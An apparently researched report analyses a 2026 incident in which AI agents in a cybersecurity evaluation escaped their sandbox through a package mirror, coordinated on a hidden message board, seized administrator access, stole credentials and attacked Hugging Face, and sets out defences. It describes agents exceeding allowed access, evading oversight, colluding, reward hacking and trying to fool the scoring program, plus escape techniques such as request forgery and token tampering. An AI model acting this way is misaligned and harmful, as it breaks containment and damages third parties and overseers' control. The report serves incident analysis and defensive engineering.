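The clearest evidence on probing comes from OpenAI's analysis of its runs of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program. During the July 2026 incident, agents in these runs improvised a message board inside the package mirror. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

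If *D* is the number of tasks discussed, the agents discussed 0.93*D* of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*D* of the 700 solved ones. Dividing one rate by the other removes *D*:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Since 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

This doesn't mean that an unsolvable task makes an agent 47 times as likely to break the rules. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that the chance of taking part could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning. An agent with a solution also has less reason to ask for help. Agents with the same task sometimes formed teams, so one agent's question could lead to much more discussion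 of that task.

The unsolved tasks also can't be treated as the impossible ones. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that ExploitGym's creators consider about 30–40% of the target programs impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. If the estimate is right, the solved tasks include some whose programs can't be exploited that way, and models must have got the correct answer to those by another route.

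An experimenter could separate these causes by giving the same agents equal time on working and deliberately broken versions of each task. OpenAI's figures are still a good reason to look for broken tasks before a large run, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish has more time and more reason to try something else.

### How training can reward probing

Suppose a training task gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for anything else, and a missing tool has made the intended solution impossible. An agent that reports the problem gets 0, while one that probes the environment and finds another way to pass with probability *p* gets *p* on average. Unless something penalises probing, training will favour it over reporting, even if probing rarely works.

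OpenAI describes a task from its own training in which an agent had to make a post on a locally hosted social media site show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had administrator privileges. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The model received a positive reward in cases like this, so training reinforced the behaviour.

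Another impossible task arose by accident. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its network rules blocked. After reasoning at length, it tried to use server-side request forgery to make the package mirror fetch outside material. The attempt failed, so this case shows that an agent probed for a way around the block, but not that training rewarded the probing.

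This can happen even when no tool is missing. In a third case, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own program's output with a hidden copy's. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted the original code and earned the reward.

When OpenAI reviewed the model's recorded reasoning, it found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during part of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. Probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks but that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

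The increase fits the reward explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent, and a model usually becomes more capable during training, so it may simply have become better at finding flaws. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a stronger test, in which investigators remove particular parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

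### What the agents knew

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Like OpenAI, they conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. They say the agents turned to the package mirror because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, so agents often thought of downloading other versions or looking online for instructions.

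OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues believe that most wanted to learn how the automated scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Of the 100 agents they examined from the busiest period of the attack on Hugging Face, about 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. An AI model classified the motives and the investigators didn't check the classifications closely, but the result suggests that hiding the answers would not have removed every reason to attack.

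The agents understood the rules. They were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task, but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part in the attack.

The study found no agent that tried to alert a person and only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task, others saw no way to do it, and none looked for a way. But agents sometimes consulted each other. One asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. This is a single case, but it suggests that an agent may accept a refusal if it has somewhere to ask.

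The investigation was less independent than its title may suggest. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts.

### Success with and without network access

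To measure how much package access helps, an experimenter would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a package source and change nothing else. None of the experiments found for this report does this.

Davidovich and colleagues come closest, although they also restricted files and administrator rights. On the 50 tasks where the official solution still worked under the strictest policy, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. It fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the other 32 tasks, which needed a different solution.

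*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) shows that a simple comparison of open and closed networks can be misleading. In 439 runs with network access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix 312 times. Among scored runs, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of packages, because the agents in the first group had found the answer. Agents also chose whether to look, so the two groups may have faced different tasks.

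Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 runs. Closing the network could therefore lower the scores of DeepSeek and Qwen far more than Claude's, even if no task needed a package. The researchers first relied on the prompt to keep the agents offline. After discovering the lookups, they discarded the pass rates from runs with web access and blocked the network itself.

A useful experiment would compare agents with no network, only a mirror, and an open network, after removing the known answers from all three environments. Until someone runs that experiment, operators can't use these figures to predict how much a mirror will improve an agent's success rate.

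### Checking that each task has a solution

Operators can avoid accidentally creating impossible tasks by checking whether each task can be solved under the restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues first ran each task's official solution inside the restricted environment. When a solution failed, they tried to write another that obeyed the limits. They adapted 32 solutions this way and found seven tasks that no permitted solution could complete. An operator who finds such a task can relax the limit, change the task or label it as blocked.

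The check takes work, but it can help identify which tasks are more likely to fail or cost more to run. The 32 tasks that needed new solutions accounted for 83.5% of the extra failures. On average, they cost 2.59 times as much to run as with full access, compared with 1.14 times for the other 50.

The scoring program needs the same check. In one task, agents had to build the database program SQLite. The original scoring program looked for it only in the standard system locations, where the restricted agents couldn't install anything, and every run failed. When the researchers also accepted a copy in the agents' working folder, 80.6% of the runs passed.

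The researchers also tested the environment before each run, trying both forbidden and permitted operations. If a required test failed, they discarded the sandbox and started another. An operator can add a test that installs a small package from the mirror, so that agents aren't given tasks that an outage has made impossible.

An operator can't run an official solution for a task that nobody has solved, but can label such tasks, watch them more closely and limit how long agents work on them. But a time limit makes the test a poorer measure of a model's maximum ability, which OpenAI was trying to find when it gave some agents a lot of reasoning time.

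### Refusals, requests and the answer "blocked"

A bare 403 error doesn't tell an agent whether it has met a deliberate rule or a fault. GitHub explains a refusal to the user, in a warning on the pull request, but the agent needs an explanation too. A proxy could return something like this:

```text
403 Blocked by policy: pypi.org is not permitted
Install packages from https://packages.example.com/pypi/simple
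To ask for a missing package: request-package NAME VERSION REASON
If you cannot continue, finish with the status "blocked".
```

pip normally shows only the phrase after the status code, so the first line must state the rule. The operator should put the rest in the agent's initial instructions as well. A clear message should save an agent from trying ten hosts that will all refuse it. It also makes the agent's later behaviour easier to judge. After a bare 403, trying another public mirror may be ordinary troubleshooting, but after this message it is an attempt to get around the policy.

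None of these studies tests whether clearer refusals reduce probing. The ExploitGym agents knew they were exceeding their task, so the operator can't substitute clear refusals for a secure proxy and mirror.

The hypothetical `request-package` command would send the request to a queue outside the sandbox. A person or an automatic rule could then check the package's name, version and age before copying it to the mirror. This gives the agent one package instead of access to an entire host. The reviewer shouldn't trust the agent's stated reason, because instructions in a malicious file might have prompted the request. In a benchmark, the reviewer also has to treat every model's requests alike, or the scores won't be comparable.

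If nobody can approve an access request in time, the agent needs an acceptable way to stop. In a coding product, it can leave the work incomplete and name the missing package, which is better than writing fake packages, as Matter's test agents did. In an evaluation, the scoring program can record blocked runs separately from failed ones.

Training is harder because rewarding an agent for reporting a blocked task changes what it learns. In the example above, if the report earns a reward of *b*, reporting earns more on average than probing as long as *b* is greater than *p*. But if every report earns *b*, the agent may also give up on difficult tasks whenever its chance of solving them is below *b*. The trainer should therefore reward a report only when a separate check confirms that the task is blocked. An evaluation that includes a few tasks known to be blocked alongside solvable ones would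 measure how often an agent honestly reports a block and how often it gives up without cause.

### OpenAI's production settings

The models in the July incident ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later created a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) from ChatGPT or Codex could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold, compared with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models.

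These results are preliminary and self-reported. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which may work better than ExploitGym's narrower rule about which flaw to use. An operator can easily try similar instructions, but should test them with the model and tools that the agents will use.

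Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a large evaluation. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked the infrastructure, about 10 still would. In July, hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after one found a way to read files from its servers and another posted a working copy of the method.

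## How agents left OpenAI's test environment through its package mirror

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in containers with no direct connection to the internet. They got out through Artifactory, the package server OpenAI had given them for installing software. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI dates the first use of this route to 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack.

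### The design and the reasons for it

OpenAI trained and tested models in what it calls a container-as-a-service environment. Each run had its own container with tools such as a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Some jobs were supposed to have no internet access, while others needed limited browsing or package installation.

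The containers fetched packages from internal mirrors, including Artifactory, instead of the public registries. OpenAI did this to reduce direct contact with the outside while still allowing necessary installations, and to make installations more reliable. Some jobs could also use a web cache, which supplied internet content under central rules. OpenAI wanted these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and visits to prohibited sites, and to show which model had made each connection.

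OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, reports that Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download packages, which made it a pull-through cache. Many jobs logged in to it with the same credential, which let them write files as well as read them. OpenAI wanted to trace connections, but the shared credential made this harder because the account name in the mirror's log couldn't identify the run.

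### From a stray file to administrator access

An agent wrote the first known file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, the agent with the impossible spreadsheet task left another file there during its failed attempt to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent in a different training run needed a protein database file that was missing from its task. It left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let the agents do all this without exploiting a software flaw.

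On 26 May, agents used server-side request forgery and some information from the notes to make Artifactory fetch material from an outside address. OpenAI's timeline is inconsistent about how far this access extended. It describes the 26 May request as establishing a relay to arbitrary outside hosts, but dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to 4 June.

The web cache was another weak point, because it let agents change things on outside sites as well as read them. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated job used it to reach Hugging Face. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, used them to create a repository, and set up a small proxy on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

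By 17 June, agents were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server. On 26 June, they exploited a flaw in an old function for renewing access tokens to turn the shared credential into administrator access. They created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes. They then installed plugins, which extend Artifactory, and used them to run commands on the server. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity made the server unavailable.

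### The rebuilt server

OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a replacement server running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. New jobs no longer received the shared credential. The responders also blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the types of request agents could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents used the replacement server to reach the public bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. The server had been running for about 47 hours, and the evaluations for no more than about a day.

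The repairs had some effect. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, and agents didn't regain administrator access until 13 July. But the new server still fetched material from the internet when an agent asked for it, so one more flaw in that function was enough to reopen the route out.

Rebuilding the server also erased the notes but did not undo what the models had learned. The research model mainly responsible for the attack had trained while agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI says this training reinforced improvised communication in some models, including this one, and probably made using Artifactory this way more obvious to them. An operator who repairs a leaking mirror should therefore also consider any models trained during the leak.

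By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board made of directory names in the mirror's cache. Wijk and colleagues say that the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough for this. Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see which packages others were downloading even before anyone left a message.

In one episode on 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to contact.

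### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 9 July, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for further attacks. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The next day, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board.

From 11 July, agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several clusters. On 12 July, an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private file into OpenAI's environment through Artifactory, so the mirror carried stolen data in as well as requests out.

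The agents didn't have administrator access to the mirror when they entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. They regained it two days later through a flaw in how Artifactory processed Ruby packages. The attack therefore depended on the mirror's ability to fetch from outside, and would probably have happened even if its administrative functions had been secure.

Leaving the test environment also gained the agents nothing. Most already had the correct answer to their task, the "flag" that proves a successful exploit, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this.

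### Discovery and containment

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before the company knew which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they continued after the alert. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained full control of a machine that hosted Artifactory. In a separate run that day, agents using a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours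 after the alert.

OpenAI identified the connection with Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

That day, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting and at first denied all outbound access from the research containers. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

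### How much other investigators can confirm

Hugging Face's evidence supports the later part of this account. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered logs from the hijacked application on Modal and compared them with its own. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the evaluation or a related one, CyberGym.

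These logs don't cover what happened inside OpenAI, and Hugging Face cites OpenAI's announcement for the escape from the sandbox. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent" in the singular, although Wijk and colleagues found that hundreds had taken part. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation, which links events at the two companies without relying on the agents' transcripts.

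Wijk and colleagues had access to the messages and transcripts, so they could confirm that agents used the mirror to communicate. But their investigation covered events only from 26 June, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the events of April and May and the staff's response to them. It has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, but it may have left some out.

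### Five properties of the mirror

OpenAI's mirror could fetch from outside, accepted writes, exposed administrative functions, served many runs at once, and had undiscovered flaws. The table compares it with a synchronised mirror that agents can only read.

| Property | Effect in the incident | In a read-only synchronised mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching from outside on request | Gave agents internet access in May and again in July | Absent, provided that a separate machine does the copying |
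| Accepting writes | Let agents store messages, credentials and keys | Absent |
| Exposing administrative functions | Let agents create accounts and run commands on the server | Absent from a plain file server, but possibly present in a full package server |
| Serving many runs | Let agents in separate runs find each other and pool their discoveries | Still present, but agents have no files in which to leave messages |
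| Undiscovered flaws | Let agents misuse the fetching and administrative functions | Still present, though a simple file server has less code to attack |

The first property mattered most, because without it the agents would have needed another way out. They might have found one, since some jobs could use the web cache, and on 19 July agents moved from the Artifactory server into much of the surrounding infrastructure. Even with a synchronised mirror, an agent that took over the file server could attack whatever else the server could reach.

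Restricting users to read-only access doesn't make a pull-through cache as safe as a synchronised mirror. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in how Artifactory handles Rust packages. A user with only read access could make the server request unintended addresses and return the responses. The flaw is rated medium, at 6.5 out of 10, but it is far more serious for an environment whose isolation depends on that server.

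The ability to write to the mirror also put its other users at risk. From 9 July, agents exploited a flaw that made Artifactory store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. They did this through the fetching function, without permission to replace the trusted image. If OpenAI had then started a container from that name, it could have run the agents' program, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. This method wouldn't work on a synchronised mirror, because a client's request never changes what the mirror stores.

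Sharing a mirror between runs is harder to avoid, because giving each run its own would prevent agents from communicating through it but multiply the storage and administration. A shared read-only server avoids most of the problem if agents can't see each other's requests. They could perhaps still signal by noticeably slowing the server, as in Lampson's covert channels, but they could hardly have exchanged exploits and stolen credentials that way.

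### The missed warnings

In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw an agent using the message board, along with other cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't describe any resulting change to the mirror. In June, it began training the model that would drive the attack, according to Willison's timeline of an OpenAI conference talk.

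A more specific warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a systematic search for services on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Agents had obtained administrator access to the mirror the evening before, and they used it for another week.

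The monitoring worked and the diagnosis was essentially correct, but staff misjudged how serious the problem was. They may have seen a port sweep as an expected part of a hacking test, although OpenAI doesn't give their reasoning. A rule that any activity outside the assigned target stops the run would have removed the need for that judgement.

By 5 July, the responders had found unauthorised administrator accounts and plugins that could run commands. They removed the intruders' access, repaired the server and returned it to use, as they might have after an ordinary intrusion. But the intruders were OpenAI's own evaluation agents, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations two days later. The leaders of the response didn't understand the importance of the message board, even though other staff had seen it in May and June.

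OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ slightly on how much the company was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is harsher, saying the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, though it relies on the same technical report for the facts.

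OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That system wasn't running on these evaluations. The claim is plausible, but the comparison favors the system because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident. The agents had also regained internet access three days before the breach, so the alert could have come after they were back online.

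### How the account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had used a great deal of computing power to look for a way out of a "highly isolated environment". It said they had exploited one previously unknown flaw in the package proxy, then moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. An update a week later identified the proxy as Artifactory and said that the models had found other flaws in it.

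The August report describes a much longer process, in which agents had been writing to the mirror since April and had reached the internet through it in May, during training rather than a hacking test. They exploited several different flaws, and a repair in July did not stop them from getting out. The package server they were allowed to contact already had an internet connection, so they didn't have to find a distant machine that had one.

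The report also changes the order of events on 9 July. In the first account, the models used the flaw in the proxy before taking control of other machines. In the later one, an agent took control of its virtual machine, found that it still couldn't connect, and then used Artifactory. The order matters for choosing a defence, because the first account suggests that stronger barriers between internal machines might have kept the agents offline, while the later one shows that they could get online without crossing those barriers.

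Even in its talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI gave a shorter history than the report does. Willison's timeline of the talk starts with a new training run on 7 May, while the report adds the file from 20 April and the warning of 27 June. The account may well change again, since OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to the early signals.

### An unforeseen flaw or a needless connection

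OpenAI attributes the failure mainly to unknown flaws in another company's software. It says it had tested the sandbox and that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Every operator relies on software with undiscovered flaws, and few would have expected such a sustained attack on a package server. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time behind the full chain of events at 3 million GPU hours.

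Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for supplying packages. In his design, an agent would send its request to a person or another agent outside the sandbox, who would put the package in a read-only location. He also asked why OpenAI hadn't made outbound traffic impossible, and said high-security tests commonly use a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction.

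Keirstead made these comments in July, when only OpenAI's first account was available. He was wrong to complain that the environment apparently had no monitoring, as the alert of 27 June shows. Having a person handle each request would also be impractical for evaluations like these, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. But his main point doesn't depend on human review. A synchronised mirror would have delivered packages just as quickly without connecting the agents' server to the internet. It would have failed only when an agent needed a package that OpenAI hadn't stocked.

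OpenAI explains why it allows package access in general, but not why it allowed live fetching during ExploitGym, so it is hard to say what the evaluation would have lost with a fixed set of packages. After the incident, OpenAI ran its research containers without Artifactory, though it acknowledged that the new restrictions slowed its research.

The Stack also describes a 1 July talk in which Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, explained how the company isolates agents. He warned that an overzealous model might try to take control of the system to be helpful. He recommended giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine, so that an agent that took control of it would still have to break through another barrier to reach the host. By then, agents had already been running commands for two days on the package server, which was outside the sandbox and so would not be secured by strengthening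 it.

Neither side is right about the whole period. In May, OpenAI could reasonably say that it hadn't foreseen the particular flaw, although Lampson's 1973 rule that a confined program's helpers must also be confined described the general risk. By 7 July that defence was much weaker, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet, use the mirror to move around the network and take full control of it. The company then resumed a test that asks agents to break into software, with a connected package server still within their reach. It had good reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw, even though it couldn't have predicted which one they would find.

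Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a reason to work on agents' behaviour as well, but it doesn't justify leaving open a connection that the task doesn't need.

### JFrog's fixes and a later flaw

OpenAI reported the token-renewal flaw to JFrog on 6 July and further flaws after the attack. On 27 July, JFrog announced fixes in version 7.161 of Artifactory. It had already protected customers of its cloud service, but companies that ran their own servers, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes for version 7.161.15.

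Besides the flaw in the handling of Rust packages, the public entries include INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), which describes another way to make the server send unauthorised requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) describes a fault in checking what an access token permits, which could give a user higher privileges. This fault resembles the June flaw, but the entry doesn't mention the incident and its description doesn't quite match OpenAI's.

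JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and presents fast repair as the main lesson. It doesn't say which event, but if it means the 5 July discovery, agents reached the internet from the patched system on 8 July. Fast repair helps against reported flaws, but these agents were finding new ones. JFrog also sells the software, so it has an interest in emphasising how quickly it issued patches rather than whether the connection was needed.

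JFrog also concludes that an upload credential left behind can give agents a shared memory. That fits the May message board, which relied on the shared credential, but it doesn't explain the July one, which agents created after OpenAI had removed that credential from new jobs.

A separate flaw, CVE-2026-82329, emerged a month later. JFrog rates it as critical and says it could let an attacker bypass authentication and gain administrative access. The company released a patch on 28 August, and The Stack reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw by 1 September. None of these accounts links it to OpenAI's agents. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists versions before 7.161.20 as affected, so a company that had installed 7.161.15 in July had to upgrade again. An attacker needs no credentials to exploit the flaw, so removing passwords from the sandbox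 would not have protected a mirror that agents could reach over the network.

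## Securing, monitoring and testing the mirror

An operator can't find every flaw in a package server, but can limit which server functions an agent can reach and where the server can connect if an agent takes it over. GitLab advises operators to treat any internal service that untrusted code can reach as internet-facing. Anything that takes over the sandbox can attack such a service, much as a stranger could attack one on the public internet.

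A package server meant only for colleagues may not meet this standard, because its administration page may be open to the whole network and many machines may share one password. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) adds that a sensitive service should check who is making each request, even one from the company's own development environment.

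### Limiting what sandboxes can ask for

Read-only access is the first protection to apply, because it stops agents from leaving files on the mirror for each other. The account that sandboxes use should permit only downloads, but that restriction isn't enough if the server accepts some changes without a password. According to OpenAI, an agent created directories for the second message board on 8 July without logging in, using MKCOL, a web request that makes a directory. OpenAI had restricted the types of request agents could send just days earlier, but MKCOL still got through. A rule that permits only GET and HEAD would have blocked it, even if nobody had thought of MKCOL.

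Each run should have its own credential, which expires when the run ends. Responders can then use the mirror's log to see which run made a request, and can cut off one run without stopping the others, neither of which was possible with OpenAI's shared credential.

In June, agents became administrators by using a flaw that GitLab identifies as CVE-2026-65616, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Separate credentials wouldn't have stopped them. An access token lists the permissions it grants and carries a signature that should reveal any change. The function for renewing tokens didn't check the signature, so an agent could edit its token to claim administrator rights and exchange it for a valid one. Installing packages never requires this function or the server's administrative and configuration functions, so the operator can block them all.

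It is safer to list the permitted addresses than the forbidden ones. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable token routes when it rebuilt the server, but on 9 July agents obtained access tokens valid for a year through another route, which belonged to the web interface. They failed to turn these into administrator access. A gateway in front of the mirror can limit both addresses and request types, as in this partial configuration for the web server nginx:

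```nginx
location ^~ /pypi/ {
    limit_except GET { deny all; }
    proxy_pass http://mirror.internal:8081;
}
location / {
    return 404;
}
```

nginx forwards only requests for paths under `/pypi/` to the mirror, and it allows only the GET and HEAD methods. Its rule for GET also covers HEAD. pip and uv need no other methods to install packages. npm also sends a POST request for its security audit, but it still installs packages if the audit fails.

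The gateway should also reject oddly encoded addresses, because it and the mirror may interpret them differently. Agents exploited a similar mismatch within Artifactory itself to replace a trusted container image.

That attack is also a reason to avoid shared storage that agents' requests can change. InfoQ cites the Cloud Security Alliance's term "trust handoff" for a flaw in which an agent stays inside its sandbox but alters something that a trusted program outside later uses. A pull-through cache is vulnerable to this because any download can add a file. Giving each project its own cache limits who can receive an altered file, but it means downloading common packages several times. With a synchronised mirror, the operator can make the web server's disk read-only.

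After an intrusion, the operator should delete the intruder's accounts and files and also replace the mirror's signing key. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens. Anyone with that key could create a new administrator token at any time, without an existing account.

### Limiting where the mirror can connect

A pull-through cache needs to contact only the registries it mirrors. For PyPI, that means pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org on port 443. If OpenAI had limited Artifactory's outbound connections to its registries, the agents' request on 8 July couldn't have reached Chromium's bug tracker. This limit is the most valuable protection for a pull-through cache because it works even if the server has an unknown flaw and an agent controls it completely.

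The mirror's outbound allowlist should contain exact host names, since `*.pypi.org` would also permit `upload.pypi.org`. Host names alone can't block publishing to npm, because developers publish packages to the same host that serves downloads. To stop a compromised mirror from publishing there, the operator needs a decrypting proxy that permits only GET and HEAD requests.

Approved registries can still be used in an attack, because strangers upload files to them. On 13 July, agents put a malicious Ruby package on a public storage platform and had Artifactory fetch it, which let them run code on the server. A list of approved registries wouldn't have stopped this if it included that platform, but a filter that admitted only approved packages could have.

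An external firewall also can't inspect traffic that stays on one machine. On 12 June, a request made Artifactory contact its own API through the loopback address, which a computer uses to reach itself. The operator should therefore require a password for that API and configure the mirror to refuse local addresses when fetching packages.

The firewall that restricts the mirror's connections should run on a separate machine. By 19 July, agents had full control of a machine that hosted Artifactory and could have changed any firewall rules there. The sandbox needs a second firewall outside its control for the same reason. When an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July, OpenAI's separate outbound controls still blocked its direct connection. The two firewalls should have different administrator credentials, because a single stolen password could otherwise let an attacker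 change both.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

An agent can leak its mirror password even if the password works for only one run. To prevent this, an egress proxy can add the password after the request has left the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a product that does this. For a mirror, it could work as follows:

1. pip requests a package listing without a password.
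2. The proxy identifies the sandbox from its connection and looks up that sandbox's key.
3. The proxy adds the key to the request and sends it to the mirror.
4. The mirror checks the key, and the proxy passes its reply back to pip.

Cloudflare, which sells this service, compares it with two alternatives. An ordinary access token is simple, but a compromised sandbox can leak it. A sandbox can instead exchange an identity token for a very short-lived access token, but many services don't support this. Strands Box, the AWS sandbox, uses placeholders, as simedw's system does. Help Net Security reports that an agent that prints its environment variables sees only placeholders for the configured keys.

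Hiding a credential doesn't stop an agent from using it. In June, an agent used the shared credential to request a renewal token, which it needed for its attack. If a proxy had added the credential to every request, the agent could have got the same token without seeing the credential. A proxy should therefore add credentials only to download requests.

The mirror should also remove credentials from its replies. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among the techniques its agents used to capture credentials. OpenAI doesn't explain the term, which normally means making a server send back the token it has just received.

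An attacker who took over the proxy could read every key it can look up and all the traffic it decrypts. They could also send requests in any sandbox's name, so the mirror would log them under the wrong run. The damage is smaller if each proxy can look up keys only for the sandboxes on its own machine and the keys allow only downloads. A proxy that also holds passwords for source code or cloud accounts is a much more valuable target.

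### Protections that fail open

GitLab's agent sandbox fails open by default, meaning that if it can't start, the session continues without its protection instead of stopping. The sandbox depends on Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) and starts only if the container image includes SRT, the session runs on a GitLab runner (the machine that executes its jobs), and the job has the system permissions SRT needs.

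If any of these conditions isn't met, the job log contains a warning, but the flow can still appear to run normally without protection, according to GitLab's guide to verifying the sandbox.

GitLab 19.6 added a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail if the sandbox can't start. An administrator can apply it to a whole installation, and a group's owner can apply it to every project in the group. Individual projects can't turn it off in their configuration files.

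This setting can be bypassed because GitLab checks only for a command named `srt`. A project that uses its own image or setup script could supply a program with that name that provides no isolation. GitLab also recommends limiting outbound traffic with a firewall on the runner's host or a network policy in Kubernetes. These limits still apply if SRT is missing or fake.

### OpenAI's changes after July

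OpenAI described its response in three publications in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared on 18 August, and the technical report and its summary followed on 26 August. The table separates finished work from work that was still under way.

| Area | What OpenAI says it has done | What it describes as unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | Removed Artifactory from the research containers | Isolating, restricting or replacing other services that high-risk code can reach |
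| Network | Deleted the private links between the research containers and the web cache | Restricting outbound access across its research clusters to approved destinations |
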